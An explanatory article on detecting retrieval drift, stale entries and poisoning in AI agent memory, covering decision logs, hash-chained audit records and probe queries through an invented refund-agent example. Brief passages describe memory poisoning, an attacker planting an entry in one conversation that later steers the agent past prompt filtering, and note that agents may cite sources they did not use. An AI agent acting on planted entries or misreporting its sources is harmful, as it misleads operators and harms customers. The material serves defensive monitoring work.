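# Detecting retrieval drift, stale entries and poisoning in the memory of AI agents

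## How an agent's memory shapes its actions, and what can change

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as issuing a refund or editing a file, and ordinary software carries them out. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so many agents have a memory, which is a store of texts outside the model. A retrieval system copies a few texts that look relevant into the model's input. The agent writes some of the stored texts, and its operators load others from documents. Memory lets an agent retain a customer's preferences or a company's rules without anyone retraining the model.

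The agent acts on the texts it retrieves from memory, and these can differ for the same task even when the model and its standing instructions (the prompt) stay the same. Retrieval drift is a change over time in which texts the same query returns. Stored texts can also go out of date, and an attacker can plant false ones. Any of these can change what the agent does without producing an error message.

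### From a stored text to an action

In a hypothetical example, an agent handles refunds for an online shop, and its memory holds two entries about approval. Entry A is the current rule, which requires a supervisor to approve refunds over $200. Entry B, which nobody deleted, is the rule that A replaced, and it allowed agents to approve refunds of up to $500 themselves.

Before the agent can find either text, an embedding model has to turn it into a vector, which is a list of numbers, commonly several hundred to a few thousand. The embedding model is a neural network trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A memory entry consists of the text, its vector and its metadata, such as source and date. The corpus is all the texts that retrieval can reach at a given time.

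The vectors go into an index, a data structure that finds the stored vectors nearest to a new one. Comparing the new vector with every stored one gives an exact answer but takes too long in a large collection, so most indexes search approximately. A common design, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each vector to a limited number of neighbours and arranges the vectors in layers, with few in the top layer and all of them in the bottom one. The search starts at a fixed point in the top layer, hops to neighbours closer to the query, and descends layer by layer. At the bottom, it keeps a short list of candidates and returns the closest (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair*). Because the search skips most of the collection, it can miss a true nearest neighbour.

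When a request comes in, the agent's software forms a query from it, and the same embedding model turns the query into a vector. The index then ranks entries by how closely their vectors align with the query's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the query vector $q$ and an entry's vector $e$:

$$\cos(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i q_i e_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}}$$

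Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths do not affect it. Ranking by cosine similarity is the most widely adopted baseline for agent memory, according to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026).

A customer now asks for $300 back. Entry A scores 0.82 against the query and entry B scores 0.79. The retrieval policy is the set of rules that decide what the system fetches and shows. It sets how many entries to take, the minimum score, any filters on date or source, and whether a later step reorders the entries. Most systems take the top-k, the k highest-ranked entries, with k often between five and ten. The refund agent has the simplest possible policy, which takes only the top entry. The system therefore adds the text of A to the model's input beside the customer's request,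 a step known as delivery, and the agent passes the refund to a supervisor.

Usually the agent also writes something back. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) puts the whole cycle into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big) \qquad\qquad M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$, the language model $\pi_\theta$ receives an input $x_t$, the current goals $g_t$ and the entries that retrieval $\mathcal{R}$ has read from the memory $M_t$, and produces an action $a_t$. The update $\mathcal{U}$ then changes the memory using the action, the environment's response $o_t$ and any reward signal $r_t$. It may add, summarise, merge or delete entries.

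The weights $\theta$ never change in this cycle. Memory affects behaviour only through the retrieval term, as *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) states explicitly. So if the input, goals and model are the same as last month but the agent behaves differently beyond its ordinary randomness, the retrieved entries are the place to look for the cause, provided that the company hosting the model has not changed it under the same name. In the second equation, the agent's actions also affect its later memory. If the refund agent wrongly approves a payment and stores a note saying so, it can later retrieve that note as a precedent, so one bad write can affect many later steps.

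### What can change while the model stays fixed

A snapshot is one fixed combination of embedding model, corpus, index, retrieval policy, prompt and language model. Operators can change the first four without changing the prompt or the language model.

Teams replace embedding models when better ones appear. Each model has its own vector space, so switching normally requires computing a new vector for every stored text. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one upgrade on a million web passages. The share of relevant passages that reached the top ten rose from 83.4% to 88.1%, but 21.5% of the new model's top ten results were outside the old model's top fifty.

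The corpus changes whenever someone adds, edits or deletes an entry, and an agent that writes its own memory does this continually. A new entry can push an old one out of the top-k results even if the old one hasn't changed.

The index is a separate part from the vectors it holds. Ma and colleagues kept the links of old HNSW graphs but replaced the vectors with ones from a new embedding model. A freshly built graph found 99.8% of the true ten nearest neighbours, while the reused graphs found between 75.5% and 99.4%, depending on which model supplied the vectors used to build the links. Every run used the same new vectors and queries, so the losses came from the graph alone.

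Changes to the retrieval policy look the most harmless, since they often alter only a single number in a configuration file. If the shop raised k from one to two, the refund agent would receive both A and B, and the language model would have to choose between contradictory rules.

Memory can also go wrong when no operator has changed anything. Suppose the shop lowers its limit to $100 and nobody edits entry A. The agent still retrieves A and approves a $150 refund, which is now wrong. Entry A has become stale because its text no longer matches the world. An entry is also stale if someone edits its text but its vector still encodes the old wording. *GLOVE* (2026) builds test environments around the first kind of staleness. In one, a simulated shopping site, "warm color" means yellow at first and red later, while the instructions and interface stay the same, so only the reward reveals the change.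 *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, notes that an old record can override a fresh observation because nothing marks the record as expired.

The remaining case is memory poisoning, in which someone other than the operator changes the corpus by planting an entry meant to steer the agent later. Ding and colleagues stress that the entry, which an attacker can write during one ordinary conversation, may take effect long after that conversation has ended. Filtering the current prompt does not help, because the harmful text is already in the store.

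### Vectors, retrieved entries, behaviour

An operator can look for changes in the vectors, in the entries that retrieval returns, and in what the agent does. A change at one of these levels may not reach the next.

The step from vectors to retrieved entries has been measured most directly on source code. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Code Changes Need Re-embedding?*, followed 2,366 functions through 8,936 real edits in ten software projects. For each function they computed the distance its vector had moved,

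$$\delta = 1 - \cos\big(E(\text{first text}),\ E(\text{last text})\big),$$

where $E$ is the embedding model, and then checked whether swapping in the new vector changed which of the correct functions appeared in any query's top ten. They looked in particular at functions whose vectors had moved more than their project's median and which already appeared in the top ten for at least three queries. Even in that group, fewer than half of the functions affected any result in seven of the ten projects. Size of movement was a poor guide by itself. In the Flask project, five functions with edits only to their documentation moved by a median of 0.024 and altered nothing, while for another Flask query, movements of 0.055 and 0.019 went with a fall in recall from 1.00 to 0.50.

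The likely reason is that the search ranks entries by score and retrieves only the top ones. With an exact search, the retrieved set cannot change if every score moves by less than half the gap between the lowest-scoring entry retrieved and the best one left out. In the refund agent, A leads B by 0.03, so A stays first if scores shift by less than 0.015, but may not if they shift by more. Zhao and colleagues suggest something similar for their functions near the edge of the top ten, though they did not measure the gaps.

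Comparisons between whole embedding models support the same conclusion. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models and found that those with closely similar vector spaces could still retrieve rather different texts. For most pairs of models, fewer than half of the texts in either model's top ten appeared in both. Adding an entry or altering k can also change what is retrieved without changing any existing vector.

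The link between retrieved entries and behaviour is even looser. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) held the model, prompt and retrieval policy fixed and enlarged only the corpus, from one portion of a web collection to seven. Across 400 questions, the old and new top-eight lists shared an average of only 1.19 documents. Yet 78.9% of answer pairs from before and after the change agreed in meaning, compared with 89.1% of repeated answers with no change. The enlargement therefore did have an effect, but a concentrated one, with 40 of the 400 questions switching consistently from one answer to another. It is unclear why so many answers stayed the same. The model may have already known them, or the new documents may have contained the same facts.

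Ning and Li tested single questions with single answers, so they leave open whether an agent that takes many steps would amplify a difference in what it retrieves or correct it along the way. The best evidence on such agents comes from *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026), which examined 8,000 recorded runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repair tasks. A judging model tracked each memory entry delivered to an agent through the rest of the run. Most delivered entries were irrelevant, and the agents did not use 51% to 80% of the relevant ones, depending on the memory system. The share of tasks they solved with memory was within 0.4 percentage points of the share they solved without it.

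How much a retrieval change affects an agent's behaviour probably depends on whether the agent can get the same information elsewhere, which has to be checked for each agent. A coding agent can read the repository, and in two of the three memory systems most deliveries restated something the agent could still see. The refund agent has no other source for the shop's approval limit, so we can't conclude from the coding agent that drift in memory rarely matters.

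Even when retrieval is good, a model can answer incorrectly. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports that a model failed 36 of 306 questions in a test that supplied all the necessary evidence by design. Two judging models both attributed 16 of those failures to losing track of a state that had changed, although human annotators tended to give that diagnosis less often.

### The refund agent after an upgrade

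Now the shop replaces its embedding model. It re-embeds every entry and rebuilds the index, and both steps work as intended. Another customer then asks for a $300 refund.

| | Entry A (current rule) | Entry B (superseded rule) | Entry delivered | Action on a $300 refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old embedding model | 0.82 | 0.79 | A | Escalate to a supervisor |
| New embedding model | 0.77 | 0.81 | B | Approve |

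*Invented figures.*

No error appears, because the search returned an entry, the entry is a rule the shop once had, and the agent followed it correctly. An alarm on low similarity scores would probably not go off either, since the best score only fell from 0.82 to 0.81. Comparing those scores means little because the two embedding models don't share a scale, and only the order within each row determines what the agent receives. The new model may even be better on average, like the upgrade that raised recall on the web passages.

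The same approval could have had other causes. Someone tidying the memory might delete A by mistake, an approximate index might miss A after a rebuild, or an attacker might plant a third entry that waives the need for a supervisor and scores above both. Someone who sees only the approved refund cannot tell which of these causes produced it.

Monitoring therefore has to answer four questions, the first two of which are whether retrieval changed and whether behaviour changed. In this example, both did. Running the same query before and after the upgrade would show that B was retrieved instead of A. A single different answer is generally weak evidence that behaviour changed, because language models can respond differently to identical calls. In Ning and Li's experiment, about 11% of repeated answers disagreed in meaning when nothing had changed.

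A change in an agent's answers can be harmful or helpful. With Ning and Li's larger corpus, the model got a question about Darth Vader's ship wrong that it had previously answered correctly, but it also named a television actor where it had previously said it did not know. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) classifies memory's effect on an answer as beneficial, harmful, ignored or neutral, which requires a known correct answer. In the refund example, somebody has to know that A is the rule in force. Whether the agent finishes its task is a poor substitute for that knowledge. Among the coding runs that Xu and colleagues examined, 23.2% of those in which memory helped still failed, and 5 of the 16 in which it did harm succeeded. If the shop lowers its limit without editing A, the memory becomes harmful with no change in retrieval or behaviour, so comparing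 the agent with its own past will not reveal the problem.

The last question is what caused the change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, separate what influenced an action from what justified it, because a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. The final output does not show which entries were in the model's input, so an investigator needs a record of those entries and of every component's version at the time. In the refund case, even that record would point to two causes. The upgrade put B first, and B was still in memory because nobody had removed it when the rule changed.

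## What to record in a decision log

A decision log records, each time an agent acts, the query, the entries that retrieval returned, the text the language model received, the versions of all components and the action itself. An operator should start one before building any tests, because detecting a change requires a baseline, and most of the baseline data soon disappears. The corpus changes with every write, and teams often discard an old index after rebuilding it. If the shop starts logging only when someone notices a wrong refund, it can't rerun last month's search to see which rule the agent received then.

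For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly work with coding agents, and 11 could not confirm which rules in their configuration files the agent had followed. Researchers have studied audit, which means reconstructing which stored records led to an action, less than retrieval. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 touch on retrieval and 88 on audit. They point out that an audit depends on what the software recorded earlier. Without that information, an investigator can read what the memory contains now but cannot trace a past action back to its sources.

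### Two records of a $300 refund

The table shows what the shop's log could contain for two $300 refund requests, one from before the shop replaced its embedding model and one from after. A hash is a short value computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash. Entry C is an unrelated note about delivery times.

| Field | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
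| Run, step and time | Run 1041, step 2, 3 March, 10:12 | Run 2218, step 2, 9 April, 15:40 |
| Query text | "approval rule for a $300 refund" | "approval rule for a $300 refund" |
| Hash of query vector | 9c1e… | 47ab… |
| Candidates, with version and score | A (v1) 0.82; B (v1) 0.79; C (v2) 0.41 | B (v1) 0.81; A (v1) 0.77; C (v2) 0.44 |
| Exact text delivered | A: "A supervisor must approve refunds over $200." | B: "Agents may approve refunds of up to $500." |
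| Source and date of that entry | Refund policy, January 2026 | Refund policy, May 2024 |
| Embedding model | embed-1 | embed-2 |
| Corpus | Up to write 5,310 | Up to write 5,874 |
| Index | Build 7 | Build 8 |
| Retrieval policy | Policy 4 (top entry only) | Policy 4 (top entry only) |
| Prompt | Prompt 12 | Prompt 12 |
| Language model | lm-3 | lm-3 |
| Action | Escalate to a supervisor | Approve |
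| Outcome, added later | Supervisor refused the refund | Paid; a review in May found the error |

*Invented values.*

Comparing the columns narrows down the cause. The prompt, language model and retrieval policy stayed the same. The corpus grew by 564 writes, but the versions of A and B did not change and no new entry came near the top. That leaves the embedding model and the index. The search found both A and B each time, so a faulty index would not explain why they swapped places. The new embedding model is therefore the likely cause.

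The shop can reason this way only because the log includes candidates the agent never received. If the log held only the delivered entry, the shop could not tell whether B had outscored A or A had gone missing. Keeping two or three times k candidates is probably enough, since a small change is most likely to promote the entries just below the cut. If the retrieval policy later reorders candidates, the log should include the scores from before and after the reordering.

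The vector hash helps when another company hosts the embedding model, because it can reveal that the company has changed the model without renaming it. But a hash shows only whether two vectors are identical, and harmless rounding differences between machines can change it too. Storing the vector itself lets the operator measure how far it moved, and a vector of 1,000 numbers takes up only about 4 kilobytes. A running count of writes serves as a version number for the corpus if the operator also keeps a history of every write. The outcome often arrives weeks later, so the operator should log it as a new event linked to the original record instead of editing that record.

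The operator should also log searches that return nothing and each removal of text from the model's input. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their history to save space, so a rule received at step 2 may be gone by step 40. For each summary, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording which identifiers and fixed constraints survived, along with a pointer to the full transcript and its hash.

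None of these fields shows that entry B caused the approval. In their survey of agent records, Wang and colleagues classify links by origin. The software running the agent can log some links, such as which text it placed in which request. A person or model has to infer others afterwards, including whether an entry influenced an action. The agent may also declare a link, for example by writing that it approved the refund under the $500 rule. Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest kind, because a model may cite a text it did not use or act on an entry it never mentions. A log should therefore label each link as logged, inferred or declared.

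An agent's own reports of which memory items it uses may still help the people working with it. In a trial with 132 participants, Zhang and colleagues compared their tool MemoSync, in which the agent makes such reports, with two ordinary memory setups. The MemoSync group did significantly better on programming tasks. Participants in that group could also edit the memory and choose where each item applied, so the reports may account for only part of the gain.

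### Retrieved, delivered and used

A retrieved entry may never reach the language model, and one that does may have no effect. Xu and colleagues built a method, MemUse, to observe these steps separately and used it to study 8,000 coding runs.

MemUse collects two sets of records. A component between the agent and its memory logs each time an entry is created, updated, searched for or delivered. For each delivery, it also logs a hash of the text and where the text should appear in the request to the language model. A separate recorder copies each request sent to the model and each response it returns. MemUse then checks whether the memory text was at the logged position.

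Recording at this boundary matters because the agent's conversation history can be incomplete. The surrounding software may insert memory text into an outgoing request without saving it, or a length limit may cut an entry short. Suppose the shop's rule read "A supervisor must approve refunds over $200, or over $50 for gift cards", and a limit removed everything after the comma. A retrieval log would contain the whole rule, even though the agent never received the part about gift cards. MemUse classifies each entry as delivered in full, clipped or unknown. If a required check fails, MemUse excludes the run's deliveries from its verdicts.

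A language model then judges whether each delivered entry was relevant and accurate, whether it added anything to what the agent could already see, whether it influenced an action, and whether that action helped or harmed. An entry counts as influential only if the agent used a specific detail from it that no earlier source had supplied for the same purpose, credited it explicitly, or changed direction to follow it immediately after delivery. Following general advice such as "run the tests" does not count by itself, since a coding agent would probably do that anyway.

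Xu and colleagues applied this to three memory systems, one of them in two configurations. MemGovern is a fixed set of cards distilled from GitHub discussions and fixes, Mem0 extracts facts from the agent's earlier conversations, and TencentDB Agent Memory stores general principles and procedures from earlier tasks. The same agent attempted all 500 tasks four times with each configuration and four times without memory.

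| Memory system | Difference in tasks solved (percentage points) | Average share of delivered entries that were relevant | Added cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGovern | +0.40 | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Mem0 (two configurations) | −0.25 and −0.20 | 1.4% | about 38% |
| TencentDB | −0.30 | 28.5% | 293% |

*Differences and added costs are relative to the agent without memory. Source: Xu and colleagues.*

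Success rates could not distinguish these systems. Without memory, the agent solved 73.0% of tasks on average, but its four attempts ranged from 71.8% to 75.0%, a wider spread than any difference in the table. The records of individual deliveries showed large differences in relevance and cost. In every system, most relevant entries went unused, and the agent acted on between 0.4% and 4.1% of the entries in an average delivery.

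Across all the runs, the agent acted on 714 entries. The judge rated 421 of them as helpful, 16 as harmful and 64 as making no difference, and could not determine the effect of the other 213. The agent first acted on about half of the 714 entries at a later step than the one where it first saw them. A log therefore needs run and step numbers that let an investigator follow an entry forward, because checking only the next action would miss many uses.

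A task's final result is weak evidence of what memory did. In 71 runs, an agent with memory solved a task that all four attempts without memory had failed, but the judge found beneficial use of memory in only 6 of them. In another 87 runs, the agent with memory failed a task that all four memory-free attempts had solved, and only one of those runs contained harmful use. Most of these reversals probably came from ordinary variation between runs, but an operator who looked only at results might have credited or blamed the memory.

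An entry's accuracy also doesn't determine whether it helps. The available evidence contradicted only 3 of the 16 harmful entries, while 10 entries that made false claims still helped, for example because testing a suggested fix revealed the real fault. Stable entry identifiers may be more useful for finding bad entries. Two of MemGovern's cards accounted for 7 of its 10 harmful entries, and every time the agent acted on either card, the result was harmful. A log that linked outcomes to entry identifiers would help an operator notice such cards.

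These verdicts are observational because Xu and colleagues did not remove an entry and rerun the task to see what the agent would have done without it. The judge also saw the correct solution to each task, which an operator monitoring live work would rarely have, although MemUse can run without it. Some MemGovern cards overlapped with the discussions and repairs behind the benchmark tasks, so MemGovern's benefits may be overstated. In the shop's log, software can record the retrieved candidates and the delivered text as facts. A judgement that the agent used B belongs in a separate field, with the name of the person or system that made it.

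### Where an entry came from

If an entry comes from a document, its source is a file and a version. An entry that the agent wrote is harder to trace, because the agent has usually summarised or combined several things. Wang and colleagues recommend storing the source type, time, author, supporting evidence, operation that produced the entry, confidence level and update history with every write. Without these, a later check can examine only the entry's wording.

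The supporting evidence is the least reliable of these fields if the agent fills it in. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories produced by automatic writers from two collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium. Their method, DerivAudit, first compared each memory with only the passages its writer had cited. It then added as many as 12 passages from elsewhere in the conversation, all found by keyword search and predating the memory.

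The citations were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo memories and 51.0% of the HaluMem ones. In about 60% of those cases, the added passages supplied the missing support, so the memory was valid but its citations were incomplete. Deleting every memory with insufficient citations would therefore remove many valid ones.

About a fifth of the memories remained unsupported even with the extra passages. One conversation described a woman who hoped to found a sports academy and mentioned separately that her friends were supportive. According to the stored memory, she was already building the academy and her friends were supporting the project. This kind of error is hard to catch because each part resembles something in the conversation. Two models supplied most of the labels, with a further blinded review where they disagreed. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of the labels. The search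 may also have missed supporting passages, so some memories labelled unsupported may have had support.

The log should therefore keep more than the writer's citations. The software can automatically record an identifier for the conversation and the point in the conversation at which the agent wrote the entry. An investigator can then search everything the writer had available, if the operator has kept the conversation.

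A "verified" mark beside an entry would be poor evidence of its accuracy. Liu and Zhao had three language models decide which memories to admit, and the models admitted 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and the checking method. Checking more details could also make a model reject valid memories. When the models also had to verify four additional details known to be true, one model's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, while another's hardly changed.

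Operators should also keep old versions of entries, since agents rewrite their memories. In Liu and Zhao's tests, one model misstated the timing of events in 8.4% of memories when it first extracted them and in 69.7% after four rounds of rewriting. Other conditions varied between rounds, so rewriting alone may not explain the whole increase. If the log contains only the latest version, nobody can find out when an entry began to describe a plan as already carried out.

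An entry's recorded origin should not be the only reason to delete it. Xu and colleagues found that 22.1% of helpful entries came from tasks the agent had failed, counting only entries whose source task had a known result. Deleting everything learned from failures would have removed these helpful entries.

### Full text, hashes and deletion

Logging the full text lets an investigator read exactly what the agent received, but it takes up space and may expose private information. A hash is small and can confirm whether the text has changed, but nobody can recover the text from it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a compromise in which each log record contains mostly identifiers, labels and hashes, with the full text stored separately. An investigator can then check the stored text against the hash in the record.

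Logging a pointer to each entry also avoids storing the same text repeatedly. In Xu and colleagues' runs, 78.2% of Mem0's deliveries and 88.4% of TencentDB's repeated an earlier delivery that the agent could still see. If an entry was clipped, the record must include the cutoff point, because a pointer to the complete entry would suggest that the agent saw all of it.

The log records themselves take up fairly little storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a size of about 512 bytes per event for logs with protective hashes. At that size, a run with a thousand events would produce about half a megabyte of records, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte daily, not counting the stored texts.

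A random sample of runs will miss rare harm. Xu and colleagues found harmful use in 16 of 8,000 runs, so a 1% sample (80 runs) would contain 0.16 harmful ones on average. Operators who can't keep everything would do better to keep every run that includes a consequential action, such as a payment or a deletion, and sample the rest. They should sample whole runs, because an entry may affect the agent many steps after it is delivered.

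How long to keep records depends on their purpose. The record of a write should last at least as long as the entry, since a planted entry can go unused for months before it affects an action. Records of actions need to go back to before the last change to any component, to provide a baseline for that change. Even routine records retain some value, because logged queries can supply material for later tests and an investigator may want to replay a logged case.

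Privacy is a reason to record less. The log contains copies of customers' messages, which a customer may ask the shop to delete. Ding and colleagues argue that deleting a memory must also remove its traces from summaries, embeddings, cached prompts and other derived records. A decision log is one more place to search for those traces, and removing whole rows from it would leave gaps in the history.

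*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for agents that could reconcile the two. The system's log keeps sensitive contents in encrypted fields, separate from the hashes and decisions. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted fields but keeps the rows, and it logs the clearing as an event. The shop could still prove that the agent approved a refund after receiving entry B, but it could no longer read the customer's message or replay the case exactly.

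The remaining hashes can still reveal erased text that was short and predictable, such as an email address, because anyone with the log could hash likely guesses and look for a match. Computing each customer's hashes with a separate secret key, and destroying that key when the customer asks for deletion, would prevent this.

### What a hash chain proves

Whoever runs an agent can usually edit its log. This matters when a customer, a regulator or a court relies on the record, though it hardly matters when the operator is looking for its own mistakes. None of the observability and provenance systems that Wang and colleagues compared is reported to protect against later editing. Their survey followed citations from 15 starting works, so it may have missed systems that do.

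The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before it. In *aiAuthZ* the hash of record $i$ is

$$h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}\big(h_{i-1},\ i,\ c_i\big),$$

where $c_i$ is the content that the hash covers, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes record 500, its content no longer matches $h_{500}$. Recomputing $h_{500}$ would break the link to record 501, and so on to the end of the log. To check the log, a program recomputes every hash from the beginning and reports the first mismatch. The method needs no special database. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) implements it with a plain text file, though without hiding the contents, so sensitive logs would also need encryption and access controls. The added delay is small, at a median of about 48 microseconds per event according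 to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

A hash chain alone does not stop someone who controls the entire log from tampering with it, because they can change a record and recompute every later hash. They can also delete the most recent records and leave a valid, shorter chain. Regularly copying the latest hash to a place the operator can't rewrite, such as locked storage or a public register, makes changes to older records detectable, because the altered chain will no longer match the copy. Records made since the last copy can still be changed or deleted without detection. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for these copies.

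Even with an outside copy, the chain shows only that the records have not changed since that copy, not that they were correct or complete when the software wrote them. If a bug caused the shop's software to log entry A while sending entry B to the model, the chain would protect the false record. It also would not reveal an action that the software never logged. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about inferred links. Protecting a judgement that B supported the approval does not make the judgement right. For the shop, comparing the log with the actual requests, as MemUse does, is probably more useful at first than a chain.

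### Standards and law

No established standard covers everything in the refund record. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing what software does, represents a run as a series of timed operations called spans. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of details such as the requested model and the number of tokens. Spans can carry additional fields, so an operator can attach candidate scores, entry versions and hashes to them without building a separate logging system. Wang and colleagues regard OpenTelemetry as a building block and found few formats that combine retrieval, memory reads and writes, tool calls and final responses.

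Work on an audit format is at an earlier stage. *Agent Flight Recorder* cites a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft specifies agent records with a SHA-256 hash chain and optional digital signatures. Such drafts may change or lapse.

In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but it does not require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection, as *Agent Flight Recorder* notes. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The shop's refund agent would probably fall outside these duties, because the high-risk category is for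 uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

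## Testing retrieval with fixed probe queries

A probe query is a fixed query that an operator runs repeatedly, each time comparing the retrieved entries with a recorded baseline. Live traffic is a poor substitute because the queries themselves vary. If the refund agent retrieves different entries this month, customers may be asking about other things, and a fixed query rules out that explanation. Probes also take little compute, since each one needs an embedding and a search but no call to the language model. They can show only that retrieval changed, so the operator has to compare the agent's answers and actions separately to find out whether it acts differently.

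### Building the probe set

The decision log is the best source of probes because it holds the query texts that the agent's software sent to the index, which can differ from what the customer typed. The shop might begin with 200 probes. It could draw 120 at random from the log, keeping each topic in proportion to its traffic, and add 40 about high-stakes actions and 40 near-ties.

Random sampling alone would miss rare problems. If a change affects a fraction $f$ of queries, the chance that $n$ random probes include at least one affected query is $1-(1-f)^n$. With 120 probes, the chance is 70% for a change affecting 1% of queries but only 11% for one affecting 0.1%. The shop should therefore write probes by hand for every rule that governs a payment, a deletion or the release of personal data, even if no customer has asked about it yet.

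Developers can also misjudge a change if their probe set leaves out some kinds of question. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a test of a reranker, a model that reorders retrieved candidates, on a benchmark of long conversations. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result. On four questions, one from each of the four most common types, the reranker raised this score by 0.001, and the developers nearly concluded that it had no effect. On 12 questions that included the hardest types, the score rose by 0.105. The first test missed this gain because it contained none of the questions that benefited, though 12 questions are still too few to estimate the size of the gain reliably.

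For some queries, such as the refund query, the last entry kept and the first one dropped score almost the same. The log's candidate scores identify these near-ties. The results of these probes will probably change first, so they are useful as an early warning. They also exaggerate how much retrieval has changed overall, so the shop should report them separately from the random sample.

For each probe, the operator records the candidates, scores and versions, as in the decision log. This baseline shows what the system did, which may have been wrong, so a person who knows the rules should also list which entries must appear and which must not. For the $300 refund, entry A must appear and entry B must not.

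Such labels go out of date. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a benchmark of 203 questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. One version uses documentation from October 2024 and the other from October 2025. The main LangChain repository supplied 50.9% of the relevant documents in the first version and 24.8% in the second, as related projects came to cover the same material. Yet the newer documentation still supported all but one of the 640 facts needed to answer the questions, as judged by a model. With labels that listed only the 2024 documents, many good results would have counted as failures. It is safer to record the fact itself in the label ("a supervisor must approve refunds over $200"), along with the entries that currently state it, and to check the label whenever one of those entries changes.

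Part of the set, perhaps a third, should stay hidden from the people who tune the system. Otherwise they will adjust k or a score threshold until the probes pass, and the pass rate will stop predicting how well retrieval works on other queries. The operator should split the set by topic, because an open probe that rewords a hidden one would reveal it. Once engineers have inspected a hidden probe to find out why it failed, the operator should move it to the open part and replace it with a new one.

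The shop also has to renew the set as its business changes. It could replace a quarter of the probes every three months, keep a permanent core, and run the old and new sets on the same snapshot at each changeover. If the old set gives a recall of 0.92 and the new one 0.88, the difference comes from the questions, and the shop should compare later results on the new set with 0.88. Kuissi and colleagues' results suggest that comparisons between systems stay fairly stable when the questions are renewed. They ranked 14 retrieval models on both versions of their benchmark, and the two rankings by recall were almost identical, with a Kendall's tau of 0.978 (1 means the same order). Agreement was weaker, at 0.692, when they ranked the models by how many of the needed facts the top 20 results covered.

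Running a probe should not alter the memory, including the entries' access times. Some retrieval policies rank recently used entries higher, so a search that updates access times could change later results. If the policy weights entries by age, one run should also use a fixed clock, to separate the effect of time passing from other causes.

### Comparing two lists of results

Suppose a probe used to return A, B, C, D and E in that order, and the labels say that the agent needs A and D. Recall@k is the fraction of the relevant entries that appear in the top k, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it:

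$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{|\{\text{relevant entries}\} \cap \{\text{top-}k\text{ retrieved}\}|}{|\{\text{relevant entries}\}|}$$

The old list has a recall@5 of 1. If D drops out, recall@5 falls to 0.5.

Jaccard similarity needs no labels. It divides the number of entries that two result sets $C$ and $C'$ share by the number of different entries in both together:

$$J(C, C') = \frac{|C \cap C'|}{|C \cup C'|}$$

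If two of five entries are replaced, the old and new lists share three of seven distinct entries, an overlap of 0.43. Some studies instead report the share of the old list that is still retrieved, here 0.6, so readers have to check which measure a figure refers to.

Both measures ignore order. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top of the list. In the form that Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, use,

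$$\text{RBO} = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^d A_d,$$

where $A_d$ is the number of entries that the two lists share in their first $d$ places, divided by $d$. The parameter $p$ lies between 0 and 1. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) explains it as the probability that a reader who has looked at one rank goes on to the next. With $p = 0.5$, the reader looks at two ranks on average, and agreement at the first rank carries half the total weight.

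The table compares three possible new lists with the old one. The RBO sum covers only the first five ranks, so identical lists would score 0.97.

| New list | Recall@5 | Jaccard | RBO ($p = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, F, G | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| B, A, C, F, G | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| B, A, C, D, E | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |

*Invented lists.*

The refund agent receives only the top entry, so the first list changes nothing for it. The third list gives the language model the superseded rule, even though recall@5 and Jaccard are both perfect. An operator should therefore compute both metrics at the k the agent uses and treat results at greater depth as background.

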